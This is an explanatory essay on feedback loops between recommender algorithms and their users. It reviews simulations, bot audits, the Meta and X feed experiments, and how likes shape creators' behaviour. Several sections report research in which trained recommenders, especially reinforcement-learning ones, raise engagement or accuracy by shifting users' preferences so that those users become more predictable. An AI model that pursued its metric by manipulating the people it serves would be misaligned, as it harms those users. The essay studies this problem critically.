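The same paper includes an example in which a forecast changes a coin's chance of landing heads. Its stable point has the formula μ/(1 − ε), which matches i₀/(1 − g). Suppose the coin would land heads 70 percent of the time without a forecast, and a forecast adds a quarter of its distance from 50 percent to that chance. Repeated retraining settles on a forecast of about 77 percent, and the coin does land heads that often. The forecast is correct, but it raised the chance of heads by about 7 percentage points.

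A forecaster could score even better by exaggerating. A forecast of 90 percent pushes the coin to 80 percent. The forecast is then off by 10 points, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170. Ordinary retraining never leads to this forecast, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the forecast changes the coin.

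### Systems that score better when people change

A recommender has the same incentive as the coin forecaster. Its accuracy improves if it learns to predict its users better, but also if its users become easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing the training method would lead a system to improve its accuracy in the second way.

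One experiment used a toy news recommender with several types of user. Showing an article on a topic always raised that user type's interest in the topic. User types that liked the top article came back more often, and the others came back less. The system was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. In one condition, the system learned from each click. In the other, the researchers trained 20 copies side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with altered copies of the highest-scoring fifth.

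Selection between copies raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests move faster and further and changed the mix of users sooner. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The measure of success was the same in both conditions, but selection favoured copies that did well over a longer period, including those that did well because they had changed their audience. A company that runs A/B tests for weeks and keeps the version with the higher engagement may be selecting in a similar way, whatever its engineers intend.

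Krueger and colleagues say that they built the shift in users into the simulation, so their experiment shows that a training method can exploit such a shift but does not show whether real readers shift in this way. They also tried to prevent this exploitation by repeatedly moving each copy to a different set of users, so that it could not benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in two very simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

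Some recommenders explicitly plan ahead. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a total reward, in this case engagement over many rounds. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared such a system with a short-sighted one that maximised only immediate engagement. They then trained a third system to plan ahead, but also rewarded it for choices that would suit users' initial preferences and the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

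All the users were simulated, so the researchers knew each user's preferences at every moment. They could score a user's choices against the user's preferences at the time, or against the preferences the user had before the system influenced them.

| System | Engagement by current preferences | Same choices by initial preferences | Same choices by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
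| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with modified goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got the most engagement, which is the only result a platform would normally see. It did this by shifting users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. The items they ended up choosing were worth nothing to them by the standard of their original preferences. The short-sighted system shifted users in the same direction, but less, so banning long-term planning would not have removed the problem.

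The modified goal largely prevented the shift, but engagement was 30 percent lower than under the unmodified system that planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though few companies would agree. Compared with the short-sighted system, engagement was less than 8 percent lower.

As in the news experiment, the researchers built in an incentive to shift users' preferences. They placed two regions in the space of possible preferences where users chose more predictably, and the systems steered users toward both. They warn that real settings may lack this feature, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. It is also unclear how many feeds use reinforcement learning. The 2022 paper cites work at YouTube and Meta in which it brought significant gains, but De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*,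 consider these methods largely experimental and not yet widespread in working products.

### What richer models change

In models of opinion, the result can depend heavily on which items the modeller makes available to recommend. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) reviews an influential early model by Rossi and colleagues (2021), which had one user and two articles at opposite extremes of a topic. The recommender made the user's opinion more extreme, and more extreme opinions increased engagement. This shift was almost unavoidable because the model included no moderate articles.

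Davidson and Ye simulated many users with opinions from −1 to 1 and offered them clips at evenly spaced positions in between. Users could like, dislike or ignore each clip, and varied in how long they watched it. The feed took account of each user's past reactions and what was popular with everyone. Populations that started out neutral were more likely to polarise, while already polarised ones did not get worse. When the pool contained only a few positions, adding neutral clips reduced polarisation and extremism. So did recommending viral clips, which gave people with different opinions something in common to watch.

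These results come only from simulation, but they count against the extreme claim that a feed would do the same damage whatever it contained, because the outcome changed with the content while the loop stayed in place. They also suggest that not all popularity signals are harmful, since the viral clips helped here.

Other recent models give users more independence. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people can decline a recommendation that doesn't suit their current opinion, and the recommender follows policies designed to limit how far opinions drift. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a simulation in which users sometimes choose items on their own between rounds of retraining. Both kinds of freedom should lower *a* in the gain model because the feed controls less of what people see, so models without them may overestimate the loop's strength.

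De Pasquale and colleagues, writing as control engineers, argue that one-off corrections may fail because the loop remains in place and can bring the problem back. The same thing happens in the gain model. Suppose Ana's sister takes a break from the app and her interest drops from ten units to five. If the gain is still 0.9, her interest will be back above nine units after 16 rounds. To make the improvement last, someone has to change *a*, *b* or i₀.

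Better prediction probably wouldn't make feeds fair. Even if a system predicted exactly how much each viewer would value each item, it would still have to rank some items above others, and people look mostly at the top. Two clips of almost equal value can therefore end up with audiences of very different sizes.

In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) propose the term "formal interaction model" for a set of equations in which the system changes something inside each user and the user's behaviour changes the system. In their example, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then rises by the quality of the video she has just seen. Her watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at 1, her attention settles at 2. Doubling the quality eventually doubles her attention and quadruples her watch time. A system that inferred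 quality from watch time alone would greatly overestimate the improvement.

The simulation by Chaney and colleagues does not meet this definition, because its users' preferences never change. The distinction matters for policy because better statistics may repair a loop that has only distorted the system's estimates of what people like. If the loop has changed what people like, the harm will remain even when those estimates are accurate.

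Dean and colleagues found that most models of recommender systems are built to predict or control effects on society, and that few researchers use them to measure what happens on real platforms. They also found that models of viewers and models of creators have developed largely separately, although they expect interactions between viewers and creators to drive outcomes such as polarisation and addiction. Pappalardo and colleagues caution that simulations depend heavily on assumptions and are poor at revealing effects that nobody anticipated. But in a simulation, researchers can change one part at a time and repeat the run exactly, which no platform allows. To estimate the gain for real viewers, researchers would need to measure how strongly a feed responds to interest and how much exposure raises interest, ideally in the same people over the same months.

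## Do feeds change what users see and think?

In 2023, Stray and colleagues proposed that researchers measure what people engage with, see and think, and described experiments to test the links between the three. These would test whether engagement changes what the feed shows, whether that changes what people think, and whether people who think differently then engage differently. All the measurements have to concern the same thing. If one team counts angry videos and another asks viewers how they will vote, researchers can't combine the two results to show a feedback loop.

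Stray and colleagues give the example of a video platform that may be pushing users towards violent extremism. Researchers would score every video for extremity. They would then use a browser extension to engage with extreme videos in the background of volunteers' accounts, and check whether the recommendations became more extreme. Next, they would add milder videos to people's feeds and survey their sympathy for violent radicalisation before and after. Finally, they would check whether people whose views had softened chose different videos. The experiments would run for perhaps six months, with enough participants to detect effects that occur only in small groups.

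They knew of no study that had done this with real users. They concluded that each link probably exists in some form, but that the effects may be small, inconsistent and dependent on context. They also concluded that researchers had measured the links in ways too different to combine into a complete loop.

A small effect at one link makes the whole loop much weaker, because the strengths of the links multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers on a common scale, that each of the three links passes on 80 percent of a change. The loop gain is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and the loop roughly doubles any change that enters it. If the middle link passes on only 10 percent, the gain falls to about 0.06 and the loop adds about 7 percent to the change.

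### What bots can measure

Engineers design recommenders to respond to engagement, but how strongly recommenders respond is an open question. Many researchers have tried to measure this with bot audits, in which automated accounts act as users and record the recommendations they receive.

Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, describe a bot for TikTok that tries to steer the feed towards a chosen topic and mood. Software transcribes each video and scores it from 0 to 1 for how close it is to the topic and how negative it is. The bot then likes, watches or skips the video, and receives a reward that depends on the next one:

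reward = 1 − (distance from the target)/√2

The most negative material on eating disorders would score 1 for both topic and negativity. If that is the target, a video that scores 0.6 for topic and 0.8 for negativity gives the bot a reward of 0.68. In the full design, the bot learns by trial and error which actions bring the feed closer to the target. Le and colleagues ran eight experiments with a simpler version on the live app. In one, the bot got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental health content as in a control run.

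That result shows how far a determined account can shift its feed toward videos about despair. It is weak evidence of how far the feed would steer Ana's sister toward them, since she isn't looking for them.

Audits of YouTube have given mixed results, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. In another audit, the same group found that videos became only slightly more extreme as bots followed more recommendations. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real people and then switched them to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history. A feed like that may respond strongly to engagement,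 but it also responds when engagement falls, so a user who loses interest in a theme can escape it.

Tests with bots tend to overstate the effect because bots' viewing is less varied than people's. A bot that always watches mountain-biking clips to the end gives the recommender a very consistent signal, whereas Ana's sister finishes some, skips others, and stops to watch a cat clip. Stray and colleagues warn that bots that choose by a fixed rule, or purely at random, can significantly exaggerate how much extreme content a platform recommends.

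Brown and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking real people to log in to their own YouTube accounts and follow fixed instructions about which recommendation to click, for more than 20 clicks in a row. According to Liu and colleagues' review, the slant of the videos correlated only modestly with the participants' ideology, and the recommendations leaned centre-right for everyone.

A bot has no opinions or moods for a video to change, so even a perfectly realistic one could test only how the feed responds to interest. In the gain model, it could help estimate that response, *a*, but not *b*.

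### Replacing the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

The largest tests of whether feeds change what people think took place during the 2020 US presidential election. Academics worked with Meta, which altered the feeds of consenting users and let the researchers survey them. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Meta recruited people in August through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys.

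In the experiment that bears most directly on ranking, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced some participants' usual feeds with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. The change lasted three months, from 24 September to 23 December. It altered what people saw considerably, as the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports:

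| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change on Facebook | Average share of Instagram feed | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Participants switched to the chronological feed also used the platforms less. They spent 37 percent more time on them each day than the average American user, while those who kept the algorithm spent 73 percent more, so the switch cut daily use by about a fifth.

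Although the ranking had a large effect on behaviour within the app, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in people's positions on political issues, in affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other), or in political knowledge.

Other experiments in the same project changed feeds in different ways, with similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. None of eight measures of attitudes changed. In a separate trial, researchers removed reshared posts, which cut the political news in participants' feeds by more than half. According to the University of Texas at Austin, participants knew less about the news afterwards but were no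 less polarized. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a six-week trial with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of some users, chosen at random, and detected no effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

The project's most recent result comes from *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), which found that cutting participants' exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70 percent had no measurable effect on their beliefs or attitudes. This could support Lubin and Gilbert, since showing people fewer bad posts made no measurable difference, but it equally supports the view that feeds have little influence on politics, with or without a loop.

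The trial also removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, according to a calculation by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, UTS, 2026). He adds that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had twice caught it posting false content. Participants may therefore have gone on seeing many false posts from sources that had not been caught.

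### Were the control feeds normal?

A trial of this kind compares people whose feeds the researchers changed with people whose feeds they left alone, but in late 2020 Meta was also changing everyone's feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. These measures altered the algorithmic feed in the middle of the experiment by Guess and colleagues, who did not report them.

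Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in the months after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. (The 68.8 percent increase in the table is the same gap, expressed relative to the algorithmic feed.) The emergency measures may account for a considerable part of this gap.

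By a rough calculation, if the measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 percent throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed, Facebook's normal algorithm would have shown about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The gap between the feeds would shrink by almost half but not reverse. The calculation is inconclusive because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures covered only part of the trial. A surge of election falsehoods could also have hidden some of the measures' effect.

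The criticism applies most strongly to the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding about political attitudes less, because the chronological feed still differed a great deal from the feed it replaced, and people's politics did not change. But that finding also comes from a version of Facebook with unusually little misinformation, and Bagchi and colleagues doubt that every result would replicate under ordinary conditions.

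Michael Wagner, the professor whom the project appointed to observe it, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. He still called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, according to Iyer.

Frances Haugen raised a different objection, which matters more for the study of feedback loops. She argued in an interview that thousands of users had already joined enormous groups by the autumn of 2020, and that posts from those groups would have flooded a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). If Facebook's recommendations had helped to fill those groups, switching the algorithm off would leave much of its earlier influence in place.

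### Half an hour on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built their own video site, which looked like YouTube. They collected recommendations from YouTube and rearranged them for the site. In four experiments, a total of 8,883 participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage for 15 to 30 minutes.

In three of the experiments, each participant started with an assigned video and after each video chose the next from four recommendations. The "slanted" system recommended three videos on the same side as the one just watched, while the "balanced" system recommended two. A viewer who picked at random would stay on the first video's side for four choices in a row 32 percent of the time under the slanted system and 6 percent under the balanced one.

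The slanted system changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but it did not detectably polarize them. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea by showing some people increasingly extreme videos and others videos that stayed at one level. Liu and colleagues report only minimal changes in attitudes across the four experiments.

This design contains a small feedback loop, since each choice influences the next set of recommendations. It is a fair test of the popular story that a few videos can radicalize a curious viewer in one sitting. Liu and colleagues stress that it can't test what happens over months. It also can't rule out effects on small groups who are unusually easy to influence.

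They did find that the assigned first video affected the attitudes of moderates. Over half an hour, the content of that one video seems to have influenced these viewers more than the slant of the recommendations did, which is some evidence against the view that content doesn't matter. But the first video also influenced which recommendations came next, so those recommendations may have contributed to its effect.

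### Switching the algorithm on

All the Meta experiments altered feeds that people had been using for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could also test moving people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, because X let users choose between the two. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users through a polling company and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. X had no part in the experiment. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

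The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed but didn't switch. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
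| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All views on policy and current news | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2 percent called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

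A feed algorithm can change political opinions within weeks, although the Meta trials might seem to show otherwise. Views on current events changed, but party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests this may be because deeper identities take much longer to change.

The direction of the shift probably reflects what the algorithm selected. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 percent more likely. Posts by news organisations were 58 percent less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by political activists were 27 percent more common. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. An algorithm that promoted other content might have shifted opinion in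 a different direction or not at all.

### Did the X experiment find a loop?

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting influence because it changes whom people follow. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see their accounts, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. The algorithm also led people to follow more conservative activists in particular and had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts.

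Following an account changes what a chronological feed contains. To check this, the researchers used data from participants who had installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, including the one they weren't using. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

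This is direct evidence of a loop among real users. The algorithm showed people certain posts, they responded by following certain accounts, and those follows changed what they would see even with the algorithm off. The finding also supports Haugen's objection to the Facebook trial. If people keep the accounts and groups they found through an algorithm, researchers who later switch it off will underestimate its effects.

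These findings rest on small samples, however. The comparison of followed accounts included only 556 people, so the difference between 8.0 and 11.7 percent amounts to about ten people. The extension data at the end of the experiment came from 599 participants across all groups, most of whom had presumably started on the algorithmic feed, as most of the sample had. The increase in posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points, but the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

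The experiment shows that the algorithm's push feeds back into what users see, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of the loop gain. Dividing that increase by the original push, which was 2.9 percentage points more conservative posts, gives a gain of about 3, which would mean runaway growth. But the first figure counts posts by conservative accounts, the second counts posts with conservative content, and the samples differ. The uncertainty in the first figure alone also allows a gain below 1.

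How long the effect lasts is also uncertain. Gauthier and colleagues infer that follows persist because, among people already using the algorithm, those who switched it off for seven weeks ended up following much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on. This is good evidence that people don't quickly unfollow accounts, but the researchers didn't take newly exposed participants off the algorithm again to see whether their new opinions faded. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that the effect could grow or weaken in the long term.

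Another possible reason why switching on had an effect and switching off did not is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had accepted the default. For instance, they were older and more likely to have a college education. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they acknowledge that traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of the contrast.

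The 2023 verdict still holds in its strict form. Gauthier and colleagues measured the political leaning of what people saw, what they thought and whom they followed, which is closer to the test than anything Stray and colleagues had found. But they randomised only the feed, so their experiment doesn't show why participants followed conservative activists. Participants' opinions may have changed, or the algorithm may have introduced them to accounts they would always have liked. In the second case, the loop runs from exposure to following and back to exposure, and the change in opinion is a side effect. Such a loop could still do harm, but changed opinions wouldn't be what drives further engagement.

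### Do changed minds click differently?

That remaining link, from what people think to what they engage with, is the least tested of the three. Researchers call it selective exposure, the tendency to choose information that fits one's existing views.

Conservatives read more conservative news than liberals do, but this correlation doesn't show that their beliefs cause their choices. To test that directly, an experimenter would have to change people's beliefs and then see what they clicked on, which is difficult and often unethical. Stray and colleagues report that many researchers instead change something else, such as whether a post displays its number of likes, and measure how strongly people still favour the side they agree with.

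The average effect appears to be weak. *Avoiding the echo chamber about echo chambers* (Guess et al., 2018), which Stray and colleagues quote, concludes that people seek out agreeable information more than they avoid disagreeable information, and that social cues can override both tendencies. People with strong views may even see more of the other side. In one study Stray and colleagues cite, people who used white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo! News users to visit The New York Times's site within the same month.

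Such figures may miss a good deal of selection. A committed conservative may read only the New York Times articles that suit a conservative outlook, or may reach the site through a friend's contemptuous post about an article. A count of site visits would record both as exposure to the other side.

People also engage with things out of contempt, so a change of mind can raise or lower engagement. Someone who turns against a politician may stop watching his speeches, or may start watching all of them to complain.

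In a 2023 study of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers showed people posts from both an engagement-ranked timeline and a chronological one, and asked after each post how they felt about the two political sides. After reading posts selected by the engagement ranking, people tended to feel better about their own side and worse about the other. If hostile posts draw engagement both from people who share the hostility and from people who resent it, the ranking can keep selecting them without anyone changing their mind.

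The survey measured feelings at the moment of reading, though, so the researchers could not tell whether they lasted. Repeated brief irritation may build into lasting dislike, or it may fade quickly each time.

### What a null result over weeks can rule out

A well-measured null result can show that an effect is unlikely. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm off, the combined measure of political views barely moved. Their published figures imply a 95 percent interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, so an average shift of 0.12 in the liberal direction, which would have mirrored the effect of switching the algorithm on, is very unlikely. Seven weeks without the algorithm therefore did not undo whatever effect it had already had. Similarly, the trials on Facebook and Instagram are strong evidence that a simple change to the feed would not have calmed American politics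 in time for the election.

Feeds can change deeper feelings, so the null results must have another explanation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025), which Gauthier and colleagues cite, used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down on X. This changed how people felt about the other party. Which posts are moved seems to matter more than whether the feed is algorithmic or chronological.

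Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced the uncivil content people saw but increased the content from untrustworthy sources. If the drop in incivility made people less hostile to the other party and the extra content from untrustworthy sources made them more hostile, average hostility could stay the same even though both changes affected it.

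Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If two users in every hundred shifted by a full standard deviation and the other 98 didn't change, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, which might go undetected even in trials this large. Exposure on Facebook was uneven enough for this to be a concern. According to UTS, 23 percent of accounts received nearly 80 percent of the content from untrustworthy sources. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect among the heaviest consumers either, but their estimates for that group are less precise.

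Three months is a short time to change a political outlook, and a slow loop would have grown only partway in that time. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the Meta project, acknowledge that they don't know why attitudes stayed the same. They suggest that the experimental changes may have been too brief, that the platforms may already have been around for too long, or that people have many other sources of information.

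The trials also changed each participant's feed while nearly everyone else's stayed the same, and extending them would not remove this limitation. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic, so the algorithm could affect them indirectly. This effect of one person's treatment on other people's outcomes is called interference. Here it makes the difference between the two groups smaller than the effect of switching a whole country to chronological feeds. Creators also kept making posts for an audience that the algorithm selected, since a few thousand people with chronological feeds gave them no reason to stop.

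## How do creators and growth targets feed the loop?

Lubin and Gilbert's argument includes two slower feedback loops that the trials on Facebook, Instagram and X could not measure. In one, creators learn which posts attract an audience and make more of them. In the other, companies learn which product changes bring growth and keep those changes.

### What likes teach creators

A post's position in the feed affects how much reward its creator gets. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's page of popular posts. Lower-ranked posts got about 40 percent less engagement, although participants rarely named rank as a reason for their choices and rated those posts no worse. A creator who sees only engagement totals can't tell how much of a post's success came from its content and how much from its position.

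The rewards are also very uneven. On TikTok, an account's most popular video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median video, according to figures in Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The hundredfold gap between the mechanic's tyre clip and the clip of the angry customer is therefore plausible.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people respond to such rewards, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed by force from an overbooked plane. The researchers used software trained on 26,000 labelled tweets to identify tweets expressing moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong,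 together with blame or a wish to punish.

They then compared the likes and shares that a person's outraged tweets received on one day with how much outrage that person tweeted the next day. They adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how they had behaved over the past week. Twice as much feedback predicted 2 to 3 percent more outrage, or about one more outraged tweet a month for someone who writes 40.

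Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect can grow over time and across a network, and that the feedback politicians receive may far more than double. But the estimate covers only the next day. Outrage would keep growing only if the feedback kept rising or if each increase in outrage outlasted the feedback that caused it. The effect was stronger among people with shorter histories on Twitter, so newcomers may learn more from feedback than the average user does.

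Tweets alone can't establish that likes cause outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 participants each. On a simulated Twitter, participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more often as the experiment went on. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those, if anything slightly faster than others learned to post outraged ones. Because participants were told to collect likes, the experiments can't show how much people care about likes without that instruction.

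People also copy those around them. Participants who had first scrolled through a mostly outraged feed tended to choose outrage on their first turn, before they had received any likes. Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *From toxicity to conformity*, likewise found that most users matched the toxicity of the chat they were in, across more than 500 million Telegram messages. Copying could spread a habit from creators the feed rewarded to many it did not reward.

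Later tests of social reward have given mixed results. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. When a hateful post received more upvotes than its author usually got, the author's next post was less likely to be hateful. Upvotes predicted more hate in the following week's posts, but not over a month or longer. For comments, upvotes predicted more hate after a week but less after three and six months. All these effects were very small. The paper also reviews a study of Gab that found no link between likes and later toxicity, and a study of X that found likes and supportive replies led to more hate.

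Hate speech differs from outrage, and Parler's users may often have posted again before the upvotes arrived. Still, if likes strongly trained most people, the effect should be clearer in a dataset this large.

The evidence is stronger for politicians, who have more to gain from an audience. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored the incivility of 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress from 0 to 100. The average rose from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. When the rude tweets among a member's last 50 had done unusually well, the next 50 tended to be ruder. Incivility did not rise in speeches on the floor of Congress. It rose 28 percent in ordinary Americans' tweets over the decade, compared with 23 percent in those by members of Congress, but the rise among politicians remained after adjusting for that trend. Twitter introduced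 its ranked feed only in 2016, so politicians may have learned some of this rudeness from likes and retweets without a recommender.

Politicians may also be learning the wrong lesson about what voters want. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* reports that US senators got more likes for dismissing their opponents than for engaging with them constructively, although the broader public, if anything, preferred the constructive tweets. Frimer and colleagues suggest that rude tweets get more likes because retweets carry them to more people. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bouchaud and colleagues found in their *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* that toxic tweets across the platform got more than twice as many likes per view.

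Outrage is only one way to win engagement. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete by putting effort into both quality and tricks such as clickbait. Engagement ranking rewards both, and it can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. Making the tricks harder can lower the average quality of what users consume.

### What happened when Facebook rewarded comments

Facebook changed its rewards for creators in 2018, and internal documents record how some of them responded. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal he gave product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He presented the change as good for users' wellbeing and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Staff also feared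 that people might eventually stop using the site, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

Under the new points system, a like was worth one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook multiplied the points according to how close the two people were.

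That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of the comments from people arguing about race. If every share and comment had counted at the top rate, together they would have been worth as much as 870,000 likes. BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

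Political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

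These reports come from organizations with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and political parties that run attack posts may prefer to blame an algorithm. No one compared the parties with similar ones that Facebook had left under the old formula. In Spain, insults and threats on political pages rose 43 percent over 15 months, but the count started with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking change. The best reason to believe the parties is that those in several countries described the same incentive and admitted to conduct that reflected badly on them.

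The attention paid to the angry emoji seems less justified. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017, and that a staff member warned this could favour controversial posts. But every emoji reaction had the same weight, and the Cato Institute points out that people used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry".

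### What Facebook did about it

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Others later focused on a part of the formula that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost reduced the spread of false content. In spring 2020 Facebook weakened the boost for posts about civic matters and health.

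Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the metric that the formula was designed to raise, so he was judging a repair to the formula by that same metric.

Facebook made other fixes to its ranking formula. Staff dropped a 2019 plan to reduce the weight of emoji reactions, but the company cut that weight to one and a half times that of a like in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. It later cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. It also reduced the weight of reshares in 2020 but left the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this helped divisive posts, since provoking an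 argument is a reliable way to get comments. In August 2021, after user surveys, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

Frances Haugen, who had leaked the documents, told a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that Facebook considered engagement-based ranking safe because its AI would find the bad content that the ranking promoted (CNN transcript, 2021). In testimony quoted on downes.ca, she added that the company had not introduced its safety systems in most of the world's languages. If she is right, the same ranking does more damage where moderation is weak. That supports the charge against ranking, but it also means that better moderation in a country such as Ethiopia could prevent some of the harm.

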